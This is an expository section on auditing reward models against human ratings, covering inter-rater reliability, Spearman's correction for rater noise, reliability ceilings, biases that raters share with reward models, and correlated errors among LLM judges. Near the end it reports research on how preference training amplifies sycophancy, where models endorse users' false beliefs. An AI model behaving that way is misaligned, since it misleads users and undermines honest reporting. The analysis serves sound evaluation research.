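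Asking the same person twice is a poor substitute for asking a second rater. A person's leniency and lasting tastes affect both answers, so only changes of mind show up as disagreement, and the ratings look more reliable than they are. The correlation between two different people counts both tastes and changes of mind as error, but it doesn't show how much of the error comes from each.

The source of the error matters when a developer compares the average quality of several policies. Averaging over more responses removes much of the noise, but not one rater's general preference for one policy's style. In benchmarks with language-model judges, only adding more judges reduces this part of the error, however many items the benchmark contains (*Ask Which, Not How Good*, 2026).

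Accounting for differences between raters can change a study's conclusion. A conventional test of Sadab and Sakhawat's emoji ratings, which ignored that other raters might have judged differently, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of language models. When the researchers treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population, none of the differences was significant. One rater strongly favoured summaries with more emojis, another slightly favoured them, and the third showed no clear preference.

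Generalizability theory can also help plan an audit. A decision study uses variances estimated from a pilot to calculate how reliable the results would be with other numbers of raters and items. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated from their data that, with 290 sentences, it would take 27 raters to rank the eight models with a reliability of 0.80, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough.

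### Reliabilities measured on model outputs

The reliability of 0.50 in the running example is close to what Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, measured for trained raters. Five language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what speakers meant in interviews with mathematics teachers. Four people rated 60 of these sentences for accuracy, nuance and coherence on a five-point scale, with three raters per sentence. The ICC for a single rater was 0.49 for nuance and coherence and 0.55 for accuracy. For the average of three raters it was 0.74 to 0.78, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. The study's form of ICC assumes that the same raters grade every item. Because different sentences had different sets of raters, differences in leniency also affected the averages, so the true reliability may be somewhat lower.

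Most preference datasets contain choices between two responses. If raters must choose one and pick the first and second about equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus 1. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.43. Kappa was highest for law and regulation, at 0.50, and lowest for the arts, at 0.35. Agreement was much lower in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where raters agreed 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive, and among the short-story readers, who agreed 53.9% of the time. Two raters like those in the running example would order two random responses the same way two times in three, slightly less often than the experts agreed on research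 reports.

Agreement can also be much higher. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 among three annotators who followed a strict protocol to compare 100 items. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 model responses, and the correlation between pairs of annotators averaged 0.967. Raters probably reach a correlation that high only when the responses differ in obvious ways. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) found a kappa of 0.52 for comparisons of conversations with dementia caregivers, where raters could also declare a tie.

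*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists four recent preference datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3, in which annotators disagreed on a substantial share of comparisons. Reward-model training usually reduces these split votes to a single majority label. A developer who receives only the majority labels cannot estimate inter-rater reliability from them.

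An audit of AI answers to workplace tasks produced a far lower figure, which is easy to misread. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, used 45,796 ratings from workers with experience in the relevant occupations. Each response had only one rating, so they could not correlate two ratings of the same response. Instead, using a test portion of the data, they randomly split each occupation's raters in half and correlated the two halves' average ratings across occupations. The median correlation over 200 splits was 0.049, which the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 converts to 0.093 for the full set of raters.

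The 0.09 is the reliability of an occupation's average, and it mixes noise from raters with differences between the tasks that fell in each half by chance. We can infer little from it about the reliability of a single worker's rating of a single response. Averages for broader job families, calculated in the same way, had a reliability of 0.73. Lyu and Thompson acknowledge that the method cannot replace repeated ratings of the same response. The 60 repeat ratings in the running example are more informative about rater noise than tens of thousands of single ratings.

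Published reliabilities for model outputs range from below 0.1 to above 0.9, depending on the task, the raters and how much the responses differ. A figure borrowed from another dataset could be badly wrong, so an audit needs its own second ratings.

### How many raters a model is worth

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, use disagreement among raters to express a model's performance as a rater equivalence, the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgment predicts another rater's label as well as the model does. To estimate it, a researcher scores the model against one rater's labels, then scores panels of one, two, three or more of the other raters against the same labels. The researcher repeats this with different raters in each role. Plotting the panels' scores against their size gives a curve, and the rater equivalence is the size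 at which the curve reaches the model's score. In one illustration it is 1.96, which corresponds to a panel with two raters for 96% of items and one for the rest.

The standard is a single rater's judgment because a majority vote can distort the result. Suppose 60% of people find each comment in a set acceptable, and a model calls them all acceptable. The model agrees with 60% of individual judgments, but it would almost always agree with the majority vote of a large panel. This argument applies where disagreement reflects real differences of opinion. If a question has a correct answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and every mistake does equal harm, Resnick and colleagues recommend testing the model against the correct answer. They prove that no panel of fixed size is guaranteed to give the same result.

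For numerical ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters, rel_k, from the reliability of a single rater, rel. That average correlates with one further person's rating at √(rel_k × rel). In the running example, the correlation is 0.50 for one rater, 0.58 for two and 0.63 for four, and it approaches 0.71 as the panel grows. The reward model also correlates at 0.50 with a single rating, so it predicts a person's rating as well as one other rater does.

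A model can agree with human raters more often than two raters agree with each other. If 80% of people prefer the first of two reports, two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time, but a model that picks the first report agrees with 80% of people. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* nevertheless calls its 71.4% agreement between raters a practical upper bound.

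Rater equivalence is hard to estimate for good models because the curve flattens. With the raters in the running example, a reward model that correlated at 0.60 with single ratings would be equivalent to 2.6 raters. At 0.65 it would be equivalent to 5.5, and at 0.70 to 49. Resnick and colleagues note that estimates from few items tend to be too high for this reason, and that a poor method of combining the panel's labels also makes the model look better than it is.

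A comparison between the model and the raters is fair only if both are measured against the same standard. In the persuasiveness study, a language model agreed with the majority of human judges 72% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 56% of the time. But a majority vote is less noisy than one person's choice, so the gap exaggerates the model's advantage. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also reports a fairer test, which set aside one judge at a time and compared both that judge and the model with the remaining judges. In 84% of these comparisons, the model agreed with the remaining judges at least as often as the person did. The model was therefore at least as good as a single rater, but a single rater's choice carries little information on this task.

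On a more clear-cut task, grading the relevance of search results, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's scores with people's average grades. The rank correlation was 0.79, against 0.77 for a second panel of human annotators, so the model's scores tracked the average grades about as well as a whole panel did.

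## Correcting a validity estimate for rater noise

In the running example, the reward model's scores correlate at 0.50 with single ratings, and half the variance in those ratings is error. No reward model can predict that error, so 0.50 understates how closely the scores follow the true scores. In 1904 Spearman showed how to correct this when the reliability of the ratings is known. His correction raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.71.

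### Deriving the correction

A rating is a true score plus an error, so the covariance between reward-model scores and ratings has two parts:

cov(score, rating) = cov(score, true score) + cov(score, error)

If the errors have nothing to do with the scores, the last term is zero, and the scores have the same covariance with ratings as with true scores. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations (SD). Observed and true validity are therefore

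r = cov(score, true score) / (SD of scores × SD of ratings)

ρ = cov(score, true score) / (SD of scores × SD of true scores)

Dividing r by ρ leaves the SD of true scores over the SD of ratings, which is the square root of the reliability. It follows that

ρ = r / √rel

and in the running example 0.50/√0.50 = 0.71.

On the seven-point scale used earlier, a response that scores one standard deviation above the reward model's average has a predicted rating 0.75 points above the mean. Its predicted true score is also 0.75 points above the mean, because the errors average zero. Ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and true scores have one of 1.06, so the same 0.75 points is 0.50 standard deviations of ratings but 0.71 standard deviations of true scores. The correction doesn't change the predicted gain in points, only the standard deviation it is divided by.

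Rating more responses does not remove the attenuation, as *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* notes. With 20,000 single ratings instead of 200, the developer would have a very precise estimate of 0.50 for the correlation, but it would still be too low. Rating each response more often does help, because it raises the reliability. If two people rated every response, the expected correlation with their average would be 0.71 × √0.67, or 0.58.

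The reliability must apply to the same kind of ratings as the correlation. Dividing 0.58 by √0.67 gives 0.71 again, but dividing it by √0.50, the figure for single ratings, gives 0.82. If a developer averages the two ratings wherever a second one exists, the data will mix single and averaged ratings, and neither reliability will apply. It is simpler to calculate r from the first ratings alone and use the second ratings only to estimate reliability.

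### Why the reward model's own noise stays in

Spearman also gave a formula for noise in both variables, which divides r by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Model scores can be noisy too. A language model that grades by sampling text can give the same response a different grade on each run. A reward model with fixed weights normally gives the same response the same score, but retraining it from a different random start will change some of its scores.

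*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accounted for this second kind of noise in neural networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people. It estimated each network's reliability from the agreement between separately trained copies. It then set the highest correlation one could expect with human ratings at the square root of the product of human reliability and model reliability.

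That calculation suits a researcher who wants to know how two underlying quantities are related, but a developer usually wants to know how well the model's scores track human judgment with their noise included. Suppose the reward model in the example is a language model that samples its grades, and two runs correlate at 0.80. Correcting for noise in both the human ratings and the model's scores gives 0.50/√(0.50 × 0.80) = 0.79, which is the validity of an average over infinitely many runs. For a developer who optimizes against a single run, the validity is 0.71, which corrects only for noise in the human ratings. A developer who plans to average five runs can audit the five-run average directly.

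Psychologists settled on the same rule for hiring tests. J. P. Guilford argued in a 1954 textbook that researchers should correct for error in the measure of job performance, since nobody wants to predict that error. They should not correct for error in the test, because employers have to choose among applicants using its imperfect scores.

### What the correction assumes

The errors must average zero and be unrelated to the true scores. Drawing raters at random for each response ensures both, because a true score is the average over a whole population of raters. Without a random draw, these conditions can fail. If the strictest raters grade all the coding questions, and the coding responses are also the weakest, the raters' strictness looks like a difference in quality. This strictness affects the second ratings as well as the first, so the reliability estimate comes out too high.

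The raters' errors must also be unrelated to the reward model's errors. If the raters and the reward model tend to make the same mistakes, the term the derivation dropped is positive and the corrected validity is too high.

Lastly, the reliability must come from the same population of raters and outputs as the correlation. For an observed validity of 0.50, the answer depends on the reliability as follows:

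| Reliability used | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected validity | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

If the reliability estimate is too low, the correction makes the reward model appear to track human judgment better than it does. Reliability can be underestimated if the developer requests second opinions only on responses that seemed hard to judge, where raters disagree more than usual. It can also be underestimated with short questionnaires. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared correlations between questionnaire scales in people's answers with those in language models' answers, and corrected only the human correlations. When the researchers repeated the correction with 16 short subscales instead of the seven full scales, the reliability estimates were too low, so the correction raised the human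 correlations too much and made the language models' correlations look weaker by comparison.

If half the variance in true scores lies between prompts, a pooled reliability of 0.50 falls to 0.33 among responses to the same prompt, as it does with a less varied base policy. A developer who measures validity within prompts should therefore divide the estimate by √0.33, because dividing by √0.50 would understate the reward model's validity.

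### Correcting accuracy on preference labels

Many audits collect choices between two responses instead of ratings. The simplest model of noise in such labels assumes that a rater reverses the correct choice with the same probability e for every pair. A reward model then agrees with a label if both are right or both are wrong. If its true accuracy is a, the observed accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, and solving for a gives

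true accuracy = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

We can estimate e from how often two raters agree. They agree if both choose correctly or both choose incorrectly, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Raters like those in the running example order two random responses the same way 66.7% of the time, so e is 0.211. The reward model's observed accuracy is also 66.7%, which the formula corrects to 79%.

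This is Spearman's correction in another form. If we rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, the formula divides the rescaled accuracy by the square root of kappa. In the example, 0.333/√0.333 is 0.577, which converts back to an accuracy of 79%.

Yet if scores are normally distributed, the corrected correlation of 0.71 corresponds to an accuracy of only 75%. The two answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about which pairs raters get wrong. In the normal model, raters err mostly on pairs whose true scores are close. A rater prefers the better response 56% of the time when the true scores are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, compared with 92% when they are two standard deviations apart.

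The reward model in the example is exactly as accurate as one rater, so the same percentages apply to it. Each puts 75% of all pairs in the true order. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of pairs. They agree on 66.7% instead, because both tend to misorder the same close pairs. The label-flip formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard, so it counts this extra agreement as accuracy.

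Real labels contain some errors of each kind, since a careless click can reverse even an easy choice. But close pairs seem to cause more reversals. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed their minds more often when their first preference had been slight. So 75% is the more believable figure for ordinary pairs drawn from the base policy. The label-flip formula fits better when every pair contains a good response and an obviously flawed one. A developer can check which noise model fits better by sorting the pairs by the gap between their reward-model scores. If raters agree more often on pairs with a wide gap, the noise is concentrated in close pairs.

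### The reliability ceiling

Setting ρ to 1 in Spearman's formula gives the reliability ceiling, r = √rel. In the running example, even a reward model that predicted every true score exactly would correlate at only 0.71 with single ratings and 0.82 with the average of two. An observed correlation above the ceiling means that chance contributed or that one of the assumptions is wrong.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, tested the ceiling by generating true scores for 1,000 simulated essays, adding random errors for two raters, and comparing the true scores with the raters' averages. Uto measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily and behaves much like a correlation when the two sets of scores have the same average and spread. With the largest errors, a scorer that gave every essay its true score reached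 0.797, close to the predicted ceiling of 0.806. The two simulated raters agreed with each other at only 0.482, which again shows that a model can score higher than the agreement between raters.

Uto then calculated the same quantities for 2,571 essays by learners of English, each graded by two people from a pool of 26. These are averages over six aspects of writing, such as grammar and vocabulary:

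| Comparison | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Perfect model with the two-rater average | 0.816 |
| Model as noisy as one rater with the two-rater average | 0.577 |
| One rater with the other | 0.501 |
| Standard model (BERT) with the two-rater average | 0.538 |
| Stronger published model (MTAA) with the two-rater average | 0.685 |

The result for the stronger model came from a different split of the data, so its distance from the ceiling is approximate.

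The ceiling and human performance are different quantities that are easily confused. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, studied recordings of English learners that about 80 trained raters had each scored for fluency. The average of their ratings has a reliability of 0.979, so the ceiling is 0.99. Uehara reports that a single rater's scores correlated with this average at 0.62, and elsewhere gives 0.73 for the median rater. Uehara's automated scorer reached 0.82, which is well below the ceiling but better than 81% of the raters. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) avoids the confusion by estimating the two quantities separately, and measures human performance by comparing each rater with the consensus of the others.

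A reward model that is as good as one rater does not necessarily have high validity. On Uto's essays, the BERT model's scores correlated at 0.571 with the two-rater average, almost exactly the correlation expected of a single rater. Dividing this by the ceiling of 0.816 gives a validity of 0.70, which leaves half the variance in true scores unexplained. When raters are noisier, a model that equals one of them has lower validity. Among the short-story readers whose individual judgments had a reliability of 0.08, a reward model as good as one reader would have a validity of only 0.28.

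Some comparisons do not even show that a model is as good as one rater. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a language model's scores correlated more strongly with the average of 16 experts than pairs of experts correlated with each other. But with raters like those in the running example, a seventeenth person would correlate at 0.69 with the average and at only 0.50 with any one of the 16, so the model would have to reach 0.69 to show that it matched a single expert.

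### Agreement where people disagree

A single reliability figure averages over easy and hard cases. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, separated these cases to see whether machine labels that appear to match human ones really do. One of their datasets has about 10,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, five people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The language model Claude 3 Sonnet labelled every pair 20 times, and the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between its most common label and the people's.

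| Sentence pairs | Share of pairs | Between people | Model majority with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Across all pairs, the model seems to agree with people slightly better than people agree with each other, but only because of the pairs that divided people. When two people label a pair differently, a third label cannot agree with them less than they agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create an illusion of human-like performance. They also simulated a labeller that chose at random. Its agreement with two simulated people looked comparable to the people's agreement with each other when those people often disagreed, and looked clearly worse only once they mostly agreed.

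Part of the pattern comes from the design. Sorting pairs by how far people agreed forces human agreement to 1.00 in one group and close to zero in another, so no model could have exceeded it on the unanimous pairs. The model was also scored against the majority vote, which is easier to match than a single rater's judgment. Uto's later results imply that a model no better than a single rater would agree with the majority more than raters agree with each other. The table therefore cannot show whether the model was better or worse than one person.

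On the sentence pairs where all five people agreed, the model's label differed from theirs 11% of the time. In a similar dataset, the figure was 20%. Rater noise can hardly explain these mistakes. A corrected correlation would not reveal them, because two reward models can have the same validity while one errs on close calls and the other on clear cases. A developer can look for such mistakes by reading the responses on which both raters agree and the reward model strongly disagrees with them.

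### Corrected estimates in recent studies

Correcting for rater noise sometimes makes little difference to the conclusion about a model. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, local people gave 3,669 ratings of how safe the streets in 494 images looked, and the software's verdicts correlated at 0.262 with the images' average ratings. A split-half calculation like Lyu and Thompson's gave a reliability of 0.525. The paper divides 0.262 by the square root of that reliability to get a corrected validity of 0.355, but it takes the square root as 0.737 when it is 0.725, so the corrected figure should be 0.36. Rater noise therefore explains only a small part of the mismatch, and most of it comes from the software.

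The same study provides a check on the method. Across individual ratings, the correlation was 0.125, and the estimated reliability of one rating was 0.138. Dividing 0.125 by √0.138 gives 0.34. The raw correlations for individual and average ratings differ by a factor of two, but the corrected ones nearly match. Correction is therefore useful for comparing audits with different numbers of raters. It cannot change which of two models does better on the same ratings, because it divides both correlations by the same number. A second version of the software, which did far better on a benchmark, had a correlation of 0.250 with the average ratings, slightly below the first version's, and would remain slightly below it after any correction.

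The correction becomes unstable when reliability is very low. Lyu and Thompson found a reliability of 0.093 for occupations' average ratings and calculated a ceiling of about 0.30, which they described as dependent on assumptions. They reported an interval of 0.010 to 0.087 for the underlying split-half correlation, which puts the ceiling anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40. Over that range, correcting an observed correlation of 0.15 could give a validity as low as 0.38 or an impossible value above 1.

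Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, obtained corrected correlations above 1, which are impossible. They tested whether their measure of how well one language model conveys a concept to another rose with the accuracy of the model's labels, and they corrected the correlation for noise in both quantities. For concepts used in peer review, it rose from 0.498 to 0.68 when they used reliabilities adjusted with the Spearman–Brown formula. When they used the unadjusted split-half correlations instead, the corrected value exceeded 1 in 42% of the random resamples they drew from the data to gauge uncertainty.

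The unadjusted figures are too low here because a split-half correlation measures the reliability of half the data, while the correlation being corrected comes from all of it. Whether the reliabilities are adjusted can change the estimate as much as the correction itself does. For code review, Spangher and colleagues report that correcting with unadjusted reliabilities raises the correlation from 0.328 to 0.62, whereas adjusted ones would raise it to about 0.48. They acknowledge that their results mixed the two conventions and list each result under both.

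### The dispute over 0.52

Personnel psychologists have long argued over whether to correct with reliabilities as low as the one in the running example. They usually put the reliability of one supervisor's rating of overall job performance at 0.52. Dividing a validity by √0.52 raises it by 39% and nearly doubles the share of variance explained. For example, a test that correlates at 0.40 with supervisors' ratings explains 16% of the variance in those ratings, but after correction it explains 31% of the variance in true performance.

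LeBreton, Scherer and James (2015) object to this practice in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*. Earlier research had found that a predictor could explain at most about 16% of the variance in job performance, but many later studies reported 16% to 36%. LeBreton and colleagues attribute much of the increase to lower standards for acceptable reliability and see little real improvement in prediction. To show the problem, they corrected the validities of several predictors, combined them, and got a suspiciously large total share of variance explained.

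An invented case shows how this can happen. Three unrelated tests that each correlate at 0.40 with ratings together explain 48% of the variance in ratings. Dividing by 0.52 turns this into 92% of the variance in true performance, which leaves almost no room for motivation or circumstances. The division is valid, because if 48% of the variance in ratings were predictable and only 52% came from true performance, the tests would capture nearly all the variance in true performance. The implausible total therefore shows that some input is wrong. The reliability may be too low, the observed correlations may be too high, or the supervisors' errors may be related to the test scores.

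Winny Shen and colleagues replied that 0.52 remains the best available estimate. Other defenders of the correction point out that three meta-analyses of separate sets of studies, covering 18,582 ratings in total, each produced 0.52. They also cite Robert Thorndike's 1949 principle that knowing the reliability matters more than having a high one, provided it is clearly above zero. On this view, leaving a correlation uncorrected amounts to assuming a reliability of 1, which everyone agrees is false.

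The meta-analyses measure how strongly two supervisors' ratings correlate, but they don't show that the variation the supervisors don't share is all error. Two supervisors may see different parts of an employee's work and both be right. Critics such as Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon therefore reject the correlation between raters as the measure of reliability. Other measures give much higher figures: 0.81 when the same supervisor rates an employee twice, and 0.86 for consistency among the items on a rating form. Correcting an observed validity of 0.25 gives 0.35 if reliability is 0.52, but only 0.28 if it is 0.81.

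Using the correlation between raters as the reliability estimate is easier to justify in a reward model audit than in a hiring study. Both raters in an audit read the same response, and individual taste counts as error when the target is a population's average judgment. The developer can also measure reliability on the audited responses themselves, whereas many hiring studies use a reliability of 0.52 taken from elsewhere.

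Low reliability is still a concern. The running example's reliability of 0.50 is no better than the supervisors', and the trained raters studied by Han and colleagues were about as reliable. At that level, the correction adds about 40% to the observed validity, and a modest error in the reliability noticeably changes the result. Even defenders of the correction recommend collecting ratings from two or three supervisors, which would raise the reliability to 0.68 or 0.76. With two raters for every response in the running example, the correction would add 22% instead of 41%.

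Critics also complain that published tables sometimes label corrected figures simply "validities", so readers mistake them for observed correlations. A developer can avoid this by reporting the corrected 0.71 together with the observed correlation of 0.50, the reliability of 0.50, and the 60 pairs of ratings behind it.

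## Errors that raters share with the reward model

The correction that raised the running example's validity from 0.50 to 0.71 assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated to the reward model's scores. That is doubtful, because a reward model learns from the judgments of people much like those who later audit it, and it can learn their preference for answers that are long, sound confident or agree with the user.

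### How a shared bias enters the correlation

Since a true score includes any bias that the whole rater population shares, we can split a rating into three parts:

rating = intended quality + B + random error

Intended quality is what the developer wants raters to judge. The bias B is the part of the average verdict that comes from something else, such as a liking for length beyond what makes an answer more useful. If the random error is unrelated to the scores, then

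cov(score, rating) = cov(score, intended quality) + cov(score, B)

The last term is positive if the reward model has learned the bias.

Suppose scores and ratings both have a variance of 1. In the running example, random error accounts for 0.50 of the variance in ratings. Suppose intended quality accounts for another 0.40 and an unrelated bias for the remaining 0.10. The covariance of scores and ratings is 0.50, of which we assume 0.30 comes from intended quality and 0.20 from the bias. The reward model's correlation with intended quality is then 0.30/√0.40, or 0.47. The observed validity of 0.50 slightly overstates this correlation, and the corrected figure of 0.71 overstates it far more. Dividing by √rel corrects for random error, but it also scales up the bias's contribution.

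The same audit result is compatible with very different reward models:

| Covariance from intended quality | Covariance from bias | Observed validity | Corrected validity | Correlation with intended quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

When the reward model does not share the raters' bias, that bias acts like extra noise, and even the corrected figure is too low. The 0.32 in the bottom row is the lowest value these variances allow. So a bias that makes up only a fifth of the variance in true scores can determine whether a reward model is good or poor, and the audit would not show it.

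Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, derived the same extra term for laboratory measurements, where a mistake in preparing a sample can shift every substance measured in it. They showed that shared error can inflate a correlation or even turn a negative one positive, and that taking more samples does not help. Their corrected formula subtracts the shared part, but using it requires knowing the size of that part, which ordinary ratings do not provide.

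### Why agreement between raters cannot reveal it

Two raters with the same bias share both intended quality and B, so their ratings correlate at 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. Without the bias, that correlation would fall to 0.40/0.90, or 0.44. The reward model's correlation with their ratings would fall to 0.32, and dividing this by √0.44 would give the right answer, 0.47. Shared bias therefore makes raters look more reliable. A guideline to reward thoroughness could increase both their agreement and their bias.

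Analyzing the same ratings further does not solve the problem. *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* describes a mathematical result that true scores with uncorrelated errors exist for any set of ratings. Classical test theory can therefore fit any pattern of agreement, whether it comes from shared good judgment or a shared bad habit.

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how badly agreement can mislead. Seven language models each judged ten times whether an answer matched a reference answer, and the judgments were checked against human labels. A standard statistical method estimated the models' error rates from the repeated judgments alone, assuming that the repeats erred independently. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Each set of repeats came from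 one model rather than from different people, but the problem is the same as when raters and a reward model share errors, because the method counts a repeated mistake as evidence that the judgment is correct.

### Judges that agree with each other more than with people

Shared errors are easy to see in automated judges, because researchers can compare the judges' scores with human ratings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* had two language models score the same 300 responses as its nine annotators, who agreed almost perfectly. The scores of LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correlated at 0.53 with each other, but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the annotators' average. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain these lower correlations, since the annotators' average had a reliability of 0.996. If the two models had nothing in common beyond what the human ratings capture, their scores would correlate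 at about 0.28 × 0.34, or 0.09, rather than 0.53.

Each model also gave identical scores on three separate runs for more than 90% of the responses. A developer who used one model as the gold label for auditing the other would see a very stable standard and a validity of 0.53. The study is small and used responses from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models. The nine annotators may also have shared biases, so the gap shows that the models share something that people do not, but it doesn't prove that the people were right.

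The study's check on response length shows that the effect of removing a bias can depend on whether raters share it. The annotators slightly favoured longer responses, with a correlation of 0.16 between rating and length. LLaMA did too (0.09), while Qwen slightly favoured shorter ones (−0.11). Removing the part of each score that length predicts lowered LLaMA's correlation with people from 0.275 to 0.265 and raised Qwen's from 0.340 to 0.364. Developers can make this adjustment for any bias they can measure, though adjusting for length also removes credit for any real value the extra length added.

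Stronger judges also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the four judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies, their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with people. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

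Rao and Callison-Burch warn that noisy labels, or a common tendency to score low, could also make judges agree more with one another than with people. On datasets with several raters per item, 62 of the 72 confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed. Some of the human labels also seem to measure something other than what they are named for. In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness correlated at 0.94 with ratings of overall helpfulness. In a set of answers to everyday questions, knowing only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written an answer was enough to predict 68% of the labels exactly, about as many as the judges got right. ChatGPT's answers may have been better, but a reward model that only recognized ChatGPT's style would do well in an audit with those labels.

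Adding more automated judges helps less than one would expect because their errors are correlated. If n judges' errors correlate at c on average, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were built by three different companies and were each 91% to 93% accurate on the same kind of task, but their errors correlated at 0.56. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

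### How preference training amplifies agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a bias in human preferences can become a stronger bias in the trained policy. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a prompt that contains a false belief, and with weak optimization, they show that

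change in agreement rate ≈ cov(agreement, score)/β

where β is the price of KL divergence and the covariance is taken over the base policy's responses. The covariance equals p(1 − p) times the score gap, where p is the share of responses that agree with the user and the gap is how much higher those responses score on average. If 20% of responses agree, they score 0.5 higher than responses that correct the user, and β is 2, the agreement rate rises by about four percentage points. A base policy that never agrees with the false belief has nothing to amplify.

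Best-of-n has a similar exact formula, in which each response's score is replaced by its score percentile raised to the power n − 1. As n grows, the outcome depends increasingly on which type of response is most common among the highest scores. A few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can then outweigh the others, even if correcting responses score higher on average.

The score gap comes from comparisons in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices, agreeing responses score higher on average whenever the average log-odds of choosing them is positive. They can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, and 1% of the time in the tenth because agreeing would be absurd. They choose it 54%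 of the time overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model learns to favour correction slightly.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The responses that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling chose wrong answers more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

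These results support the account of optimization well. They are weaker evidence that biased raters caused the gap, because the experiment measured reward models, not raters. A reward model can also prefer a wrong answer because it does not know the right one. However, the paper cites earlier work in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

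These errors would barely show up in an ordinary audit. If 5% of prompts contain a false belief, a random sample of 200 responses includes about ten relevant cases, too few to change the overall correlation much.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Some ratings reflect neither a sound judgment nor a shared bias. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, sort raters' answers into four types. A genuine preference is a view the rater held before being asked. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A non-attitude is a response from a rater who has no view but has to answer, and a measurement artifact comes from misunderstanding the task.

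To find examples, the researchers searched PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, for people who had rated an identical exchange more than once. In 44 cases, one person's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers relied on their own reading to classify the cases, and they examined only inconsistent answers, so the 44 cases do not show how common non-attitudes are overall.

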